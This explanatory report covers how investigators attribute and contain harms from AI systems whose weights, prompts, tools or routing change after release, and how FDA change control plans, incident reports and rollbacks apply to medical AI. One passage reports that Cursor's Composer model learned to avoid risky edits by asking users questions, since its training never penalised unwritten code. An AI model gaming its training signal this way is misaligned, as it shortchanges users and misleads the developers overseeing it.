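# Attributing and containing incidents in AI models that keep changing after release

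## What can change in an AI system after release

Companies keep changing AI systems after release. Between January and June, a chatbot or coding assistant may get a retrained model, new instructions and different tools while keeping the same name and appearance. When such a system harms someone, an investigator has to find out which change was responsible, an operator has to stop the harm, and a company, regulator or court has to decide who is accountable. In this report, an incident is any event in which an AI system caused harm or could easily have done so.

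Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training process has adjusted until the software gives useful output. The product that people use contains much more than the model. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) is a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate. It defines the model as the mathematical construct that draws an inference from new data, and the device as the product built around one or more models. The same distinction applies to a chatbot. A system's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour at a given moment, including the weights.

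### The parts of a configuration

Suppose a hotel chain runs a booking assistant on a language model rented from another company. A guest writes, "Can I move my booking to Friday?" Last month, the assistant responded to this request by looking for a free room, quoting the fee and asking the guest to confirm. Each row below gives one change that could alter the reply.

| Part | Who usually controls it | A change, and what the guest then gets |
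|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers learned in training | The model company | A new model takes "Can I" as an order and moves the booking at once |
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | The hotel | A new line asks for short replies, and the assistant leaves out the fee |
| Retrieved documents: pages that the system looks up and adds to the prompt | The hotel, or whoever publishes the pages | Someone uploads last year's price list, and the assistant quotes the wrong fee |
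| Memory: notes kept from earlier conversations | The guest and the assistant, within software that the hotel or the model company runs | A note reading "prefers the cheapest rate" leads to a room with no right to cancel |
| Tools: outside programs that the model can call | The hotel or its booking-software supplier | The supplier replaces "change date" with "cancel and rebook", and another guest takes the room in between |
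| Filters: separate checks that block or alter messages | The model company, the hotel, or both | A stricter filter blocks card numbers, and the guest cannot pay the fee |
| Routing: software that picks which model handles a request | Whoever runs the service, often the model company | Short questions go to a smaller model, which picks the wrong Friday |
| Serving software: the programs that run the model and choose each word from its probabilities | The model company or a cloud host | A new routine picks unlikely words more often, and a booking number occasionally comes out wrong |

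The middle column matters as much as the last. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that each party in such a chain usually sees and controls only its own parts, so nobody sees the whole, and that testing the parts one at a time will miss faults that come from combining them. In one of their constructed cases, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the result a mental health crisis, and the passing complaint becomes a formal report, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh reason from cases like this one and do not measure how often they occur, but their point about visibility is hard to dispute, because the hotel cannot inspect the model company's router,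 and the model company has no reason to know that the hotel's supplier changed a booking function.

Configurations can also change while a system is in use. In October 2026 OpenAI began to let developers replace the whole tool list of an agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools) during a session. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), some of the new tools take effect at the model's next call. The same update made the shortening of long conversations run in the background by default, even for developers who had changed nothing. Some agents also write their own memory as they work. A record of only the configuration on a given day may therefore not be detailed enough to explain one bad reply.

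### Locked, adaptive and continually learning models

Of the eight parts, regulators give the most attention to the weights, and they have long distinguished models by how the weights change. A locked model changes only when its maker deliberately releases a new version. An adaptive model receives updates in distinct, numbered steps after release. A continual learning model learns from use, without a separate release for each change.

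Some sources don't distinguish between the last two. The digital health glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning. A 2019 FDA discussion paper likewise used both terms for algorithms that keep learning after distribution and may then give a different output for the same input. The difference matters to investigators because numbered steps leave a series of versions to compare, while continual learning leaves none unless someone saves copies along the way. Numbered steps also give a regulator something definite to approve, and the FDA now approves some planned updates in advance.

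The difference between them can be small. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI assistant, retrains its Composer model on what users do with the model's suggestions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and, if the results hold up, releases the new version. This takes about five hours. Because each version is tested and released separately, Composer is an adaptive model by the definition above. But at full pace the cycle would produce about 33 versions a week, and a trend can build up across versions that each looked acceptable. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions instead, because the training never penalised it for code it had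 not written. The company discovered the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the training signal.

### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Most businesses that build on a language model never handle its weights. They send requests to a model name, and the model company decides which version that name refers to. A snapshot is a version with fixed weights and its own dated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a name that the company can point to a newer version at any time. A customer who calls an alias can therefore get a different model over time, even if no individual version changes.

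OpenAI, for example, pointed its alias chat-latest to a newer model on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and announced each change in its changelog. Customers would not have seen the changes in their own code. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page says that snapshots exist to keep behaviour steady, but the only name it lists for this model is chat-latest. A customer who wanted September's version in December would therefore have no dated name to request. Google offers a similar "latest" alias for its Gemini models and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the underlying model. Its "stable" names each point to a specific model that, Google says, "usually" does not change.

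A missing date is no longer a reliable sign that a model name is an alias. Anthropic has left the date out of model names since its 4.6 generation, and its *Model IDs and versioning* states that a name like claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to one fixed snapshot. The older claude-sonnet-4-5 has the same format but is an alias, so the snapshot it refers to can change. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists only an undated name, under a heading about locking in a version. Anyone reconstructing an incident therefore has to look up what the name meant at that company on the day of the incident.

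Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the configuration. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay the same. It says such an update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI's changelog records that on 25 September 2026 the company corrected how two of its models received images, without changing the models' names. OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

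### Three questions that "attribution" runs together

Attributing an incident can mean identifying which change caused the harm, which organisation made that change, or who must pay, report or face a penalty under the law.

The party that caused an incident and the party responsible for it are often different. Suppose the hotel's supplier replaces the "change date" function with "cancel and rebook", and a guest loses a room as a result. The supplier's change caused the loss, but the supplier may not owe the guest anything. The guest's contract is with the hotel, the hotel may have ignored a notice about the new function, and the supplier's terms may exclude the loss. Or suppose the model company points an alias at a new model and the assistant gets worse. The model company made the change, but the hotel chose to use an alias that it knew would be pointed at new models.

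Technical evidence can settle the causal question and sometimes the organisational one. It also provides facts relevant to the legal question, such as who had notice of a change and who could have tested it, but the legal answer also depends on statute and contract. An investigator who reports that "the model update was responsible" has answered only the causal question, but readers will tend to assume that the other two have been answered as well.

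### The replay test

To find the responsible change, an investigator can use a replay test, which runs an incident's recorded inputs many times under the old and new configurations and compares how often each one fails. To test a single part of the system, the two configurations must differ only in that part.

Engineers also use "replay" to mean reconstructing the original run from stored responses. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which presents a recorder for agent runs, distinguishes this from running recorded inputs on a live model. Reconstruction shows what happened but cannot show how often it would happen again, because the model never runs. A second document on the recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), describes running an agent again as "a new experiment, not a reproduction". This also applies to a replay test, which is why the test needs so many runs.

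Language models are random by design. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the serving software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are drawn. An investigator can try to remove the randomness by setting it to zero, but Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, another record-and-replay tool, cite earlier findings that outputs can differ between identical requests even then. Some models no longer offer the setting. For example, OpenAI noted when it released GPT-6 Astra that the model accepts no custom temperature.

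If a configuration fails in 4% of runs, twenty reruns will all come out clean about 44% of the time, and it takes 74 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a fault that appears twice in a thousand runs, it takes about 1,500. An engineer therefore has almost no grounds for closing the case after three clean reruns of the guest's message.

The test also depends on what someone saved before anyone knew there would be an incident. Chawla and Koul record every point at which a rerun could diverge (each model call, tool call and routing decision) with its input, its output, the model version and the sampling settings. For the hotel, a usable record would hold at least:

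- the guest's messages and the full system prompt, word for word
- the documents and memory notes that the model actually received
- each tool's definition, the arguments the model sent to it and the answer that came back
- the exact model name, what it pointed to at the time, and the settings
- whatever the model company will disclose about its filters, routing and serving software

The tool answers and documents matter because the information in them can change after the incident. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents for financial tasks, recommends keeping the information that was available during the run, since a later lookup may return something else. If no room was free for Friday at the time of the incident but one is free now, the rerun tests a different situation.

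With those records, the tester replays the stored tool answers and runs only the suspect part live. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes doing this with a new model or prompt version and comparing, step by step, whether the agent reaches the same observations and verdict. Replaying the suspect part as well would hide the effect of a repair. Chawla and Koul built six small test cases in which a tool lacked a safety check, and compared their method with one that took every answer from the record. The fully recorded version gave the same result whether or not the tool had been repaired, because the repaired code never ran. Their method distinguished the repaired tool from the unrepaired one in all six cases. The cases are simple and use simulated responses in place of the model, so they show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about messy real incidents.

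Real runs are harder to replay because a new configuration may call a tool that the old one never called, leaving no recorded answer to use. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that only two of ten tool-using workloads could finish when the recorder supplied stored model responses, because it could not yet supply stored tool responses. Several changes can also arrive at once. When OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models, it also changed how its interface handles a developer's instructions, so a customer comparing GPT-6.2 with its predecessor may unknowingly be testing both changes.

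An administrator can edit or delete entries in an ordinary log database unnoticed, and the company that keeps the logs may be the one under suspicion. NovaFabric adds a cryptographic signature and a timestamp to each record, which makes later tampering detectable. This does not stop someone who holds the signing key from signing a false record.

### Two changes and one failure: an invented example

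The numbers in this continuation of the hotel example are invented. In the same week, the hotel adopts the model company's newly released weights and adds a forceful line to its system prompt saying that the assistant MUST settle every request in a single reply. Soon afterwards, a guest asks about moving a booking to Friday, and the assistant cancels the existing booking without asking for confirmation. The hotel replays the guest's message 1,000 times under each of the four combinations of old or new weights and old or new prompt, and counts the unconfirmed cancellations.

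| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 2 | 4 |
| **New weights** | 3 | 40 |

On their own, the new weights add one failure and the new prompt adds two. Together they produce 40 failures, when the total would be about five if the effects simply added up. Neither change alone explains the harm. The old model probably did not follow the forceful line strictly and kept asking for confirmation, while the new one obeys it.

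Model companies know about this kind of interaction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that prompts written to get older models to use their tools may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse them, because those models respond more strongly to the system prompt. It suggests replacing capitals and "MUST" with ordinary wording.

The hotel's findings will depend on how it searches. If it starts from the old configuration and adds one change at a time, it gets 3 and 4 failures, and neither change appears to be the cause. If it starts from the failing configuration and removes one change at a time, failures drop from 40 to 4 or 3, and both changes appear to be causes. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the failures to whichever change came last. Removing changes one at a time can also miss causes, because if either of two changes is enough to cause a failure, removing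 one leaves the failure in place. Searching in both directions is safer. If all eight parts had changed, a full test would need 256 combinations, whereas adding each change to the old configuration and removing each from the new one would take 18, including the two starting points.

With 1,000 runs per configuration, chance alone could easily produce the differences between the counts of 2, 3 and 4. By the usual statistical standards, telling a true rate of 2 in 1,000 from one of 4 in 1,000 would take roughly 12,000 runs per configuration. The count of 40 is clearly higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 54. All of these rates apply to one guest's message, so the hotel would have to replay a wider sample of conversations to learn the rates for other guests.

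So the combination of the two changes caused the extra failures, and the changes came from two companies. One way to divide the blame further is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's effect over the two possible orders of making the changes. It assigns 18.5 of the 38 extra failures to the weights and 19.5 to the prompt. This is a rule for sharing out a total, and it doesn't show that each company caused about half the harm, because removing either change would prevent nearly all of it.

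This helps with containment, which means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading, whether by rollback, restriction or shutdown. Rollback means restoring an earlier configuration, or part of one. The hotel can restore its old prompt within minutes and bring the count down to 3. It can go back to the old weights and reach 4, if it called them by a fixed name and the model company still offers them. It could also take away the assistant's ability to cancel bookings, which would work even before anyone had run a replay.

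None of these steps restores a guest's lost room, and a partial rollback carries its own risk. If the new weights and the new prompt went live together, no guest has ever used the new weights with the old prompt. That combination needs revalidation, which means testing a changed system again to see whether the evidence for its safety and performance still holds. The 1,000 replays show that it seldom cancels a booking without being asked in response to one message. They don't show how it handles refunds, complaints or a guest writing in another language.

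## Approving updates in advance: the FDA's change control plans

The hotel can restore an old prompt or try a new one without asking permission, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States has less freedom to change it. The FDA authorises a device based on evidence about a particular version. A significant change puts that evidence in doubt, so the maker normally has to apply again.

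For AI devices, the FDA can now also authorise some changes before the maker has made them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. The plan lists future changes and the tests each must pass. After authorisation, the maker can release those changes without a further application.

### When a change needs a new application

A maker can apply in three ways. In a 510(k) submission, it shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), for the riskiest devices, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate.

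A company with a 510(k) clearance must submit a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to what the device is for. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, which needs a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. For smaller changes, the maker mainly has to update its own records.

Retraining can easily cross these thresholds, since its purpose is often to change which patients the device flags. A company that retrained an X-ray reader every quarter might have to file four applications a year, and would be tempted to save up its improvements or leave an ageing model in place. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) acknowledges in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that traditional review can delay important updates.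 Under a PCCP, the FDA examines the method and the pass mark in advance, and the maker later applies them to a model that the FDA has not seen.

### From discussion paper to law

The idea goes back to a 2019 discussion paper in which the FDA asked the public 18 questions. In December 2022 Congress gave it a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under 515C, a change needs no PMA supplement or new 510(k) if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan. Section 515C covers PMA and 510(k) devices; for De Novo devices, the FDA relies on another section of the Act.

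The FDA then published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The two differ little. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considers the new title the most noteworthy change, because it covers all AI and not only machine learning. In August 2024 the FDA also published a draft that extends change control plans to devices without AI. In *AI as health care*, Scott, Prebula and Kontos list finalising that draft among the agency's priorities for 2026.

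The FDA reissued the AI guidance in August 2025, apparently without changing the procedure. Its web page for the 2025 version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists no changes and describes the same three parts of a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same application routes, decision flowchart and example scenarios as the 2024 version. The only available explanation for the reissue is a single line in a trade newsletter, *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), which reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. That is plausible, because the 2024 text took its definitions of AI and machine learning from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

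The FDA may also have edited the 2024 guidance without changing its date. In a list of patient characteristics, the FDA's own copy, dated 4 December 2024, has "sex" where the transcript in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) has "gender". The difference could instead be a transcription error.

### What a plan contains

A plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. They may concern how well the device performs, which inputs it accepts, or how it serves a particular group of its patients. In the guidance's hypothetical cases, a maker of skin-lesion software plans to support more phones and tablets, and a maker of ventilator software plans to retrain its model for patients with a condition for which it previously had too little data. Every change must keep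 the device within its intended use. In general, it should also keep the device within its indications for use, which name the condition and the patients the device is for.

The description should also state whether software will make each change automatically or a person has to act, review or decide first. The FDA calls automatic changes to a model "continuous learning" and is willing to consider plans that include them. It suggests that the maker limit the range of automatic updates and recommends discussing them with reviewers before applying. It says updates could come once a year or less often, or continuously as the device adapts to new data.

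However, continual learning is hard to fit into the rest of the scheme, because each change has to meet predefined criteria and a new version generally needs a new identifier. A device that learned from every patient would have to test itself on held-back data after each update, and its maker would have to decide how much learning counts as a new version. A maker that solved both problems by testing and numbering batches of learning would have built an adaptive model instead. In all six of the guidance's hypothetical devices, the manufacturer rather than the device prepares and tests the change.

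The maker also chooses between global updates, which go to every device on the market, and local updates, which adapt the device to one hospital or even one patient. For a local update, the maker should explain which local conditions would justify it.

The second part of the plan is the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The FDA designed the protocol's four components for reviewers, but each also leaves records that could help someone investigating an incident (see the last column).

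| Component | What the maker sets out | What an investigator could learn from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect, label and store new data, and keep test data away from developers | Whether patients like the one harmed were in the training and test data |
| Retraining | Which processing steps may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data | Which parts of the model could have changed |
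| Performance evaluation | The study design, measurements, statistical tests and pass marks | Which faults the maker tested for, and how narrowly the update passed |
| Update procedures | How the update reaches users, what the maker tells them, and how it monitors the device afterwards | Which version was in use, and what its users knew about it |

The FDA recommends a table that links each planned change to a specific method under each of these headings. It also expects test data to generally come from different hospitals than the training data. A model can do well at a site it was trained on by learning features specific to that site, such as the settings of one scanner, and a test at the same site would not reveal this.

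Performance evaluation covers the whole device, not only the model. The maker should compare the updated device with both the original version, which has none of the planned changes, and the most recent version. If each update could lose up to two percentage points of accuracy against its predecessor and still pass, five updates could lose ten points. Comparison with the original prevents this slow decline, which resembles the trend that Cursor found across versions of Composer. An update can also beat the original but be worse than the version hospitals now use, which only a comparison with the latest version would show.

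Section 515C applies the same principle to competitors. A company that names an updated device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it through a later submission.

In the last part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The assessment should compare the device after each single change with the unmodified device, discuss how one change affects another, and describe the cumulative effect of all of them. For a plan with two changes, this covers the same four combinations as the hotel's table. With three changes, the single and cumulative comparisons cover five of the eight combinations, and the three pairs are covered only if the maker discusses them. Because the maker writes the assessment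 before the changes exist, it can only predict an interaction like the hotel's. The maker would have to find any actual interaction during performance evaluation, where the FDA recommends testing changes both individually and together.

### Failed tests and departures from the plan

The protocol should state that if an update fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and will not implement the update. IMDRF likewise expects a mechanism that keeps failed changes out of use. If a maker recorded only its successes, it could retrain until some version passed by luck, and nobody could tell how many attempts it had taken.

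The FDA allows a second test only if a root cause analysis shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. A corrupted data file would presumably qualify. The maker carries out this analysis and does not need the FDA's agreement before retesting, so a company under commercial pressure could persuade itself to disregard a bad result.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. But a recommendation, including the one to withhold failed changes, has legal consequences once a maker writes it into an authorised plan. If the maker does not or cannot follow the plan, the FDA treats this as a deviation, which would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under device law. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

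Before releasing a significant change, the maker has to check whether the plan lists it and whether the work followed the protocol. If both are true, the maker documents the change and needs no new application. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the plan lists the change but the maker departed from the protocol, the maker will probably need a new application. A maker can always skip a planned change, or submit an ordinary application for it, without deviating from the plan.

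In the ventilator example, the maker retrains its model on new data for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. (A reference standard is the best available way of establishing a patient's true condition, and the maker scores the model against it.) The FDA authorised this change, but the maker still needs a new application, even if the new model is excellent, because the FDA agreed to a particular way of testing the model and the maker used another. The deviation would not by itself show that the new model had caused an injury.

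The FDA does not review each update before release, so it relies heavily on the maker's quality system, which is its internal procedures for controlling design, testing and records. The FDA must refuse a plan for a PMA device if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls do not meet the quality rules, and in some circumstances it may withhold a 510(k) clearance for similar reasons. The protocol is partly meant to make the maker generate and keep the information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. If the maker later applies for another change, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. In an investigation, much of the detailed evidence about an update may therefore exist only in the maker's own files.

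The plan, like the device, has versions. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the final guidance gained a section on version control. The letter authorising a device gives its plan's title and version number, and changing an authorised plan will generally need a new submission. An investigator therefore has to establish both which version of the device was in use and which version of the plan governed the update.

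### A hypothetical patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor. An AI model looks for patterns that occur when a patient is becoming unstable. When it finds one, an alarm alerts staff to act promptly.

The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Frequent false alarms may lead staff to ignore real ones. The plan requires a statistically significant improvement in the false alarm rate. It also requires that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the model detects, fall below the original device's by no more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

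The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the following ones are invented. The original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points, so the maker must show that the retrained model detects at least 87%. In testing, the model detects 1,780 of 2,000 recorded emergencies, or 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87.6% to 90.3%. The whole interval lies above 87%, so the model passes on sensitivity. If it had detected 178 of only 200 recorded emergencies, the result would still be 89%, but the interval would run from about 84% to 93%. The model would fail because the test could not rule out an unacceptable loss. If a plan sets a pass mark without fixing the amount of test data and the statistical method, the maker's later choices can affect the result.

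In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the labelling, informs users and documents the change, but does not need to submit a new application.

In the second scenario, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add this ability to the device's indications for use, which requires a new application because the plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

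The requirement serves a purpose even when the software has only become more capable, because prediction raises questions that the original tests did not address. The maker would have to decide how far ahead of instability a warning must come to count as correct. It would also need a rule for patients whom staff treat after a warning and who never become unstable, since the warning could have been false or the treatment could have worked. Nurses also need different instructions when an alarm sounds for a patient who still looks well than when the patient is already deteriorating.

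In the invented example, the original device misses about 100 of 1,000 emergencies and the updated one about 110. If the updated device misses an emergency and the patient dies, the miss alone is weak evidence that the update was to blame, because the original missed nearly as many. Replaying the patient's recorded signals through both versions would be more informative. The update caused the miss if only the updated version misses the emergency, but not if both do.

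A net increase of ten misses could mean that the new model misses 40 patients the old one would have caught and catches 30 the old one would have missed. The plan allows this as long as the total stays within the margin, accepting a possible small loss of sensitivity in return for fewer false alarms. So an investigator could show that the update caused a particular patient's missed alarm, and the maker could correctly reply that the update did what the FDA had authorised.

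### What a plan offers after an incident

To connect an injury with an update, an investigator first has to know which version the patient was treated with. US rules require most medical devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code on the label that must change with each new version or model. The labelling should also describe the version the user has, including any changes specific to the site. Makers must keep their quality records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release.

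Appendix A of the FDA guidance adds a long list of questions that a maker might answer in its protocol. Several bear directly on incidents:

- How will users see which version produced a result?
- Can users decline an update?
- How will the maker track adverse events for different updates?
- What will it do if an update brings more adverse events than earlier versions did?
- How will it track wrong diagnoses that do not meet the definition of an adverse event?
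- Will it rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model, and tell anyone if the results differ in a way that matters clinically?

The last of these is close to a replay test, but the maker would run it routinely after an update instead of waiting for an injury. It could find the 40 patients the monitor newly missed, even if overall sensitivity fell only slightly. Letting users decline an update also helps investigators, because they can compare old and new versions running at the same time in different hospitals. However, hospitals that decline updates may also differ from the others in other ways.

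Tracking adverse events by update works much better for global updates than for local ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a device normally contributes to one injury per 10,000 uses, that each hospital uses it 5,000 times a month, and that an update doubles the risk. If 100 hospitals receive the update, injuries rise from about 50 a month to about 100, and someone will notice. If one hospital receives its own local version, injuries there rise from an average of one every two months to one a month. Distinguishing that rise from chance could take years, and reports from other hospitals would help little because they run different versions.

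The 2024 guidance mentions rollback once, in the last question of Appendix A. The FDA asks whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable", and notes that not every question in the appendix applies to every submission. Makers are therefore asked to consider rollback but not required to include it, and the guidance would not prevent the FDA from authorising a plan that does not mention it.

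The qualification makes sense for some devices. If an update to the skin-lesion software added support for a new phone, a rollback would leave clinics that had bought that phone without a working device. Staff may also have learned instructions that do not match the restored version. Still, a maker could explain the difficulty and say what it would do instead, such as switching off one function. The FDA is much firmer about updates that fail before release than about those that fail afterwards. A maker should commit in advance to withholding an update that misses its pass mark, but it need not say what rate of injuries would lead it to withdraw one that passed. The general rules on recalls still apply, but they do not provide a working earlier version or set in advance when to restore it.

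### Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published five guiding principles for PCCPs. The MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* presents them as a way to keep the three jurisdictions aligned. IMDRF's 2026 document covers similar ground for a wider group of countries and for medical software in general. It states that a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, should take account of the device's whole life cycle, and should keep changes within the original intended use. Neither the principles nor the IMDRF document is binding, and IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept such plans.

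Health Canada published its own guidance on machine learning devices in February 2025, and manufacturers can include a change plan when they apply for a licence. The main difference from the American scheme is that the regulator can attach terms and conditions to the licence, which Health Canada (2023) proposed doing in a draft of the guidance where machine learning or a change plan leaves some uncertainty. RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reported a Health Canada official as saying that the regulator has begun to require monitoring after sale for higher-risk devices, to check that the data collected are applicable to the broader Canadian population. Such monitoring could reveal a problem that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator foresaw when they agreed on the plan.

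Japan has had a comparable scheme, known as IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a maker's plan for future changes, and the maker then notifies the regulator of each change made under the plan. An American maker, by contrast, documents a planned change in its own quality records and makes no new submission. The Japanese scheme requires some paperwork from makers, but it gives the regulator a running list of updates to consult when reports of harm arrive.

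### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to PCCPs is that they cover only changes a company can foresee and test. The company has to name the change, the method and the pass mark, possibly years ahead, in a field where techniques change within months. If a better type of model or a new kind of sensor appears, the plan is of little use. In the FDA's example, the skin-lesion software needs a new application before it can use images from a thermographic camera, because the plan covered only ordinary cameras.

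The FDA has legal and practical reasons for the limit. Before it authorises a plan, it must determine whether the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to a predicate, taking into account every change in the plan. It cannot do this for a change that nobody has described. Section 515C also requires the device to stay within its intended use. The FDA says most changes to the indications for use would be difficult to assess in advance, but it may allow a few, such as specifying use with an additional device. It also wants plans to contain few changes so that it can review them faster.

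These reasons are convincing up to a point. A plan that permitted any improvement would in effect let the maker review itself. The maker can still make changes outside the plan, but they must go through the review that every significant change used to need. The limit does little to hinder routine retraining.

This limitation matters more after an incident, because the repair is often a change that nobody planned. If the patient monitor missed emergencies in patients with pacemakers, the maker might want to add an input that identifies those patients. A plan written to reduce false alarms would not cover that change. If the change was significant, the maker would have to apply to the FDA, and in the meantime either leave the faulty version in use or take it out of service. The FDA does not explain in the guidance whether returning to an earlier version counts as a modification. A maker could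 settle the question by describing rollback in its plan, along with the injury rate or test result that would trigger it, so that the FDA would have agreed in advance to at least one response to an unforeseen fault.

The limit also assumes that the maker decides when its model changes. A company that builds a device on another company's language model may be unable to describe the next update because the supplier has not yet decided what it will be.

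## Incident reports, recalls and updates of cleared medical AI

If an update released under a change control plan causes harm, the FDA will usually find out from incident reports or from the maker's notice that it is correcting the device. An investigator then needs those records to show which version was running when the patient was hurt, but nearly a third of the reports about AI devices do not give the date of the event.

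### Who has to report

A maker must report to the FDA when it has information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The rule, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), allows 30 calendar days. A separate eCFR rule on 5-day reports shortens this to five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me*.

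An incident report records a suspicion that a device contributed to an injury, and doesn't require proof. In MDCPP's copy of *21 CFR Part 803*, a device has "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor. Possible reasons include failure, poor design and poor labelling.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Each entry has an event type (death, injury or malfunction), fields for details such as the date, the place and the reporter's occupation, and a written account. An investigator can identify the version from the unique device identifier if the maker changed the identifier with the update and the reporter recorded it. Otherwise the investigator has to compare the date of the event with the maker's release records.

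### Reporting a rollback

Under eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, a maker that starts a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days, unless it has already covered the action in a required incident report. eCFR's *General Provisions* define a correction as an action, such as a repair, modification or adjustment, that leaves the device where it is. A removal takes the device elsewhere for the same purpose.

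Restoring an earlier model modifies the device in place, so a rollback made to reduce a health risk is a correction that the maker must report, even though the rules do not mention rollback. The risk need not be grave, since the definition of a health risk includes temporary and reversible harm. A maker that runs the model on its own servers probably has the same duty, because devices still under its control are exempt only if it has not released them for use.

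Under the FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), the rollback is also a recall only if it fixes a device that violates the law, such as one that performs worse than its maker says. In one of the FDA's examples, a blood test sold as having 95% sensitivity has dropped to 90%. Bringing it back to 95% would generally be a recall, whereas improving a test that already has the claimed 95% sensitivity to 98% would be an enhancement.

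The change control guidance leaves open whether a rollback needs a new application. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives a partial answer for devices with a 510(k). A correction may need a new 510(k) if it alters the device "rather than simply restoring it to its original specifications". A change meant to make the device significantly safer after adverse events is likely to need one. A full rollback may therefore be a maker's quickest lawful repair.

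The FDA has not discussed the cases below. The answers apply the FDA's definitions to the intensive care monitor described earlier, assuming the monitor has 510(k) clearance.

| What the maker does | Report as a correction? | Recall? | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the cleared version because the update missed more emergencies than its labelling states | Yes | Generally yes | Apparently not |
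| Restores the cleared version after injuries, although the update performed as stated | Yes | Possibly not | Apparently not |
| Adds an input so that the model recognises patients it was missing | Yes, if this reduces a health risk | Only if the device was violating the law | Likely |
| Restores the cleared version because it runs faster | No, but the maker must keep a record | No | Apparently not |

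An intermediate version, released under a change control plan, is harder to classify because its specifications differ from the original ones, even though the FDA authorised the method that produced them.

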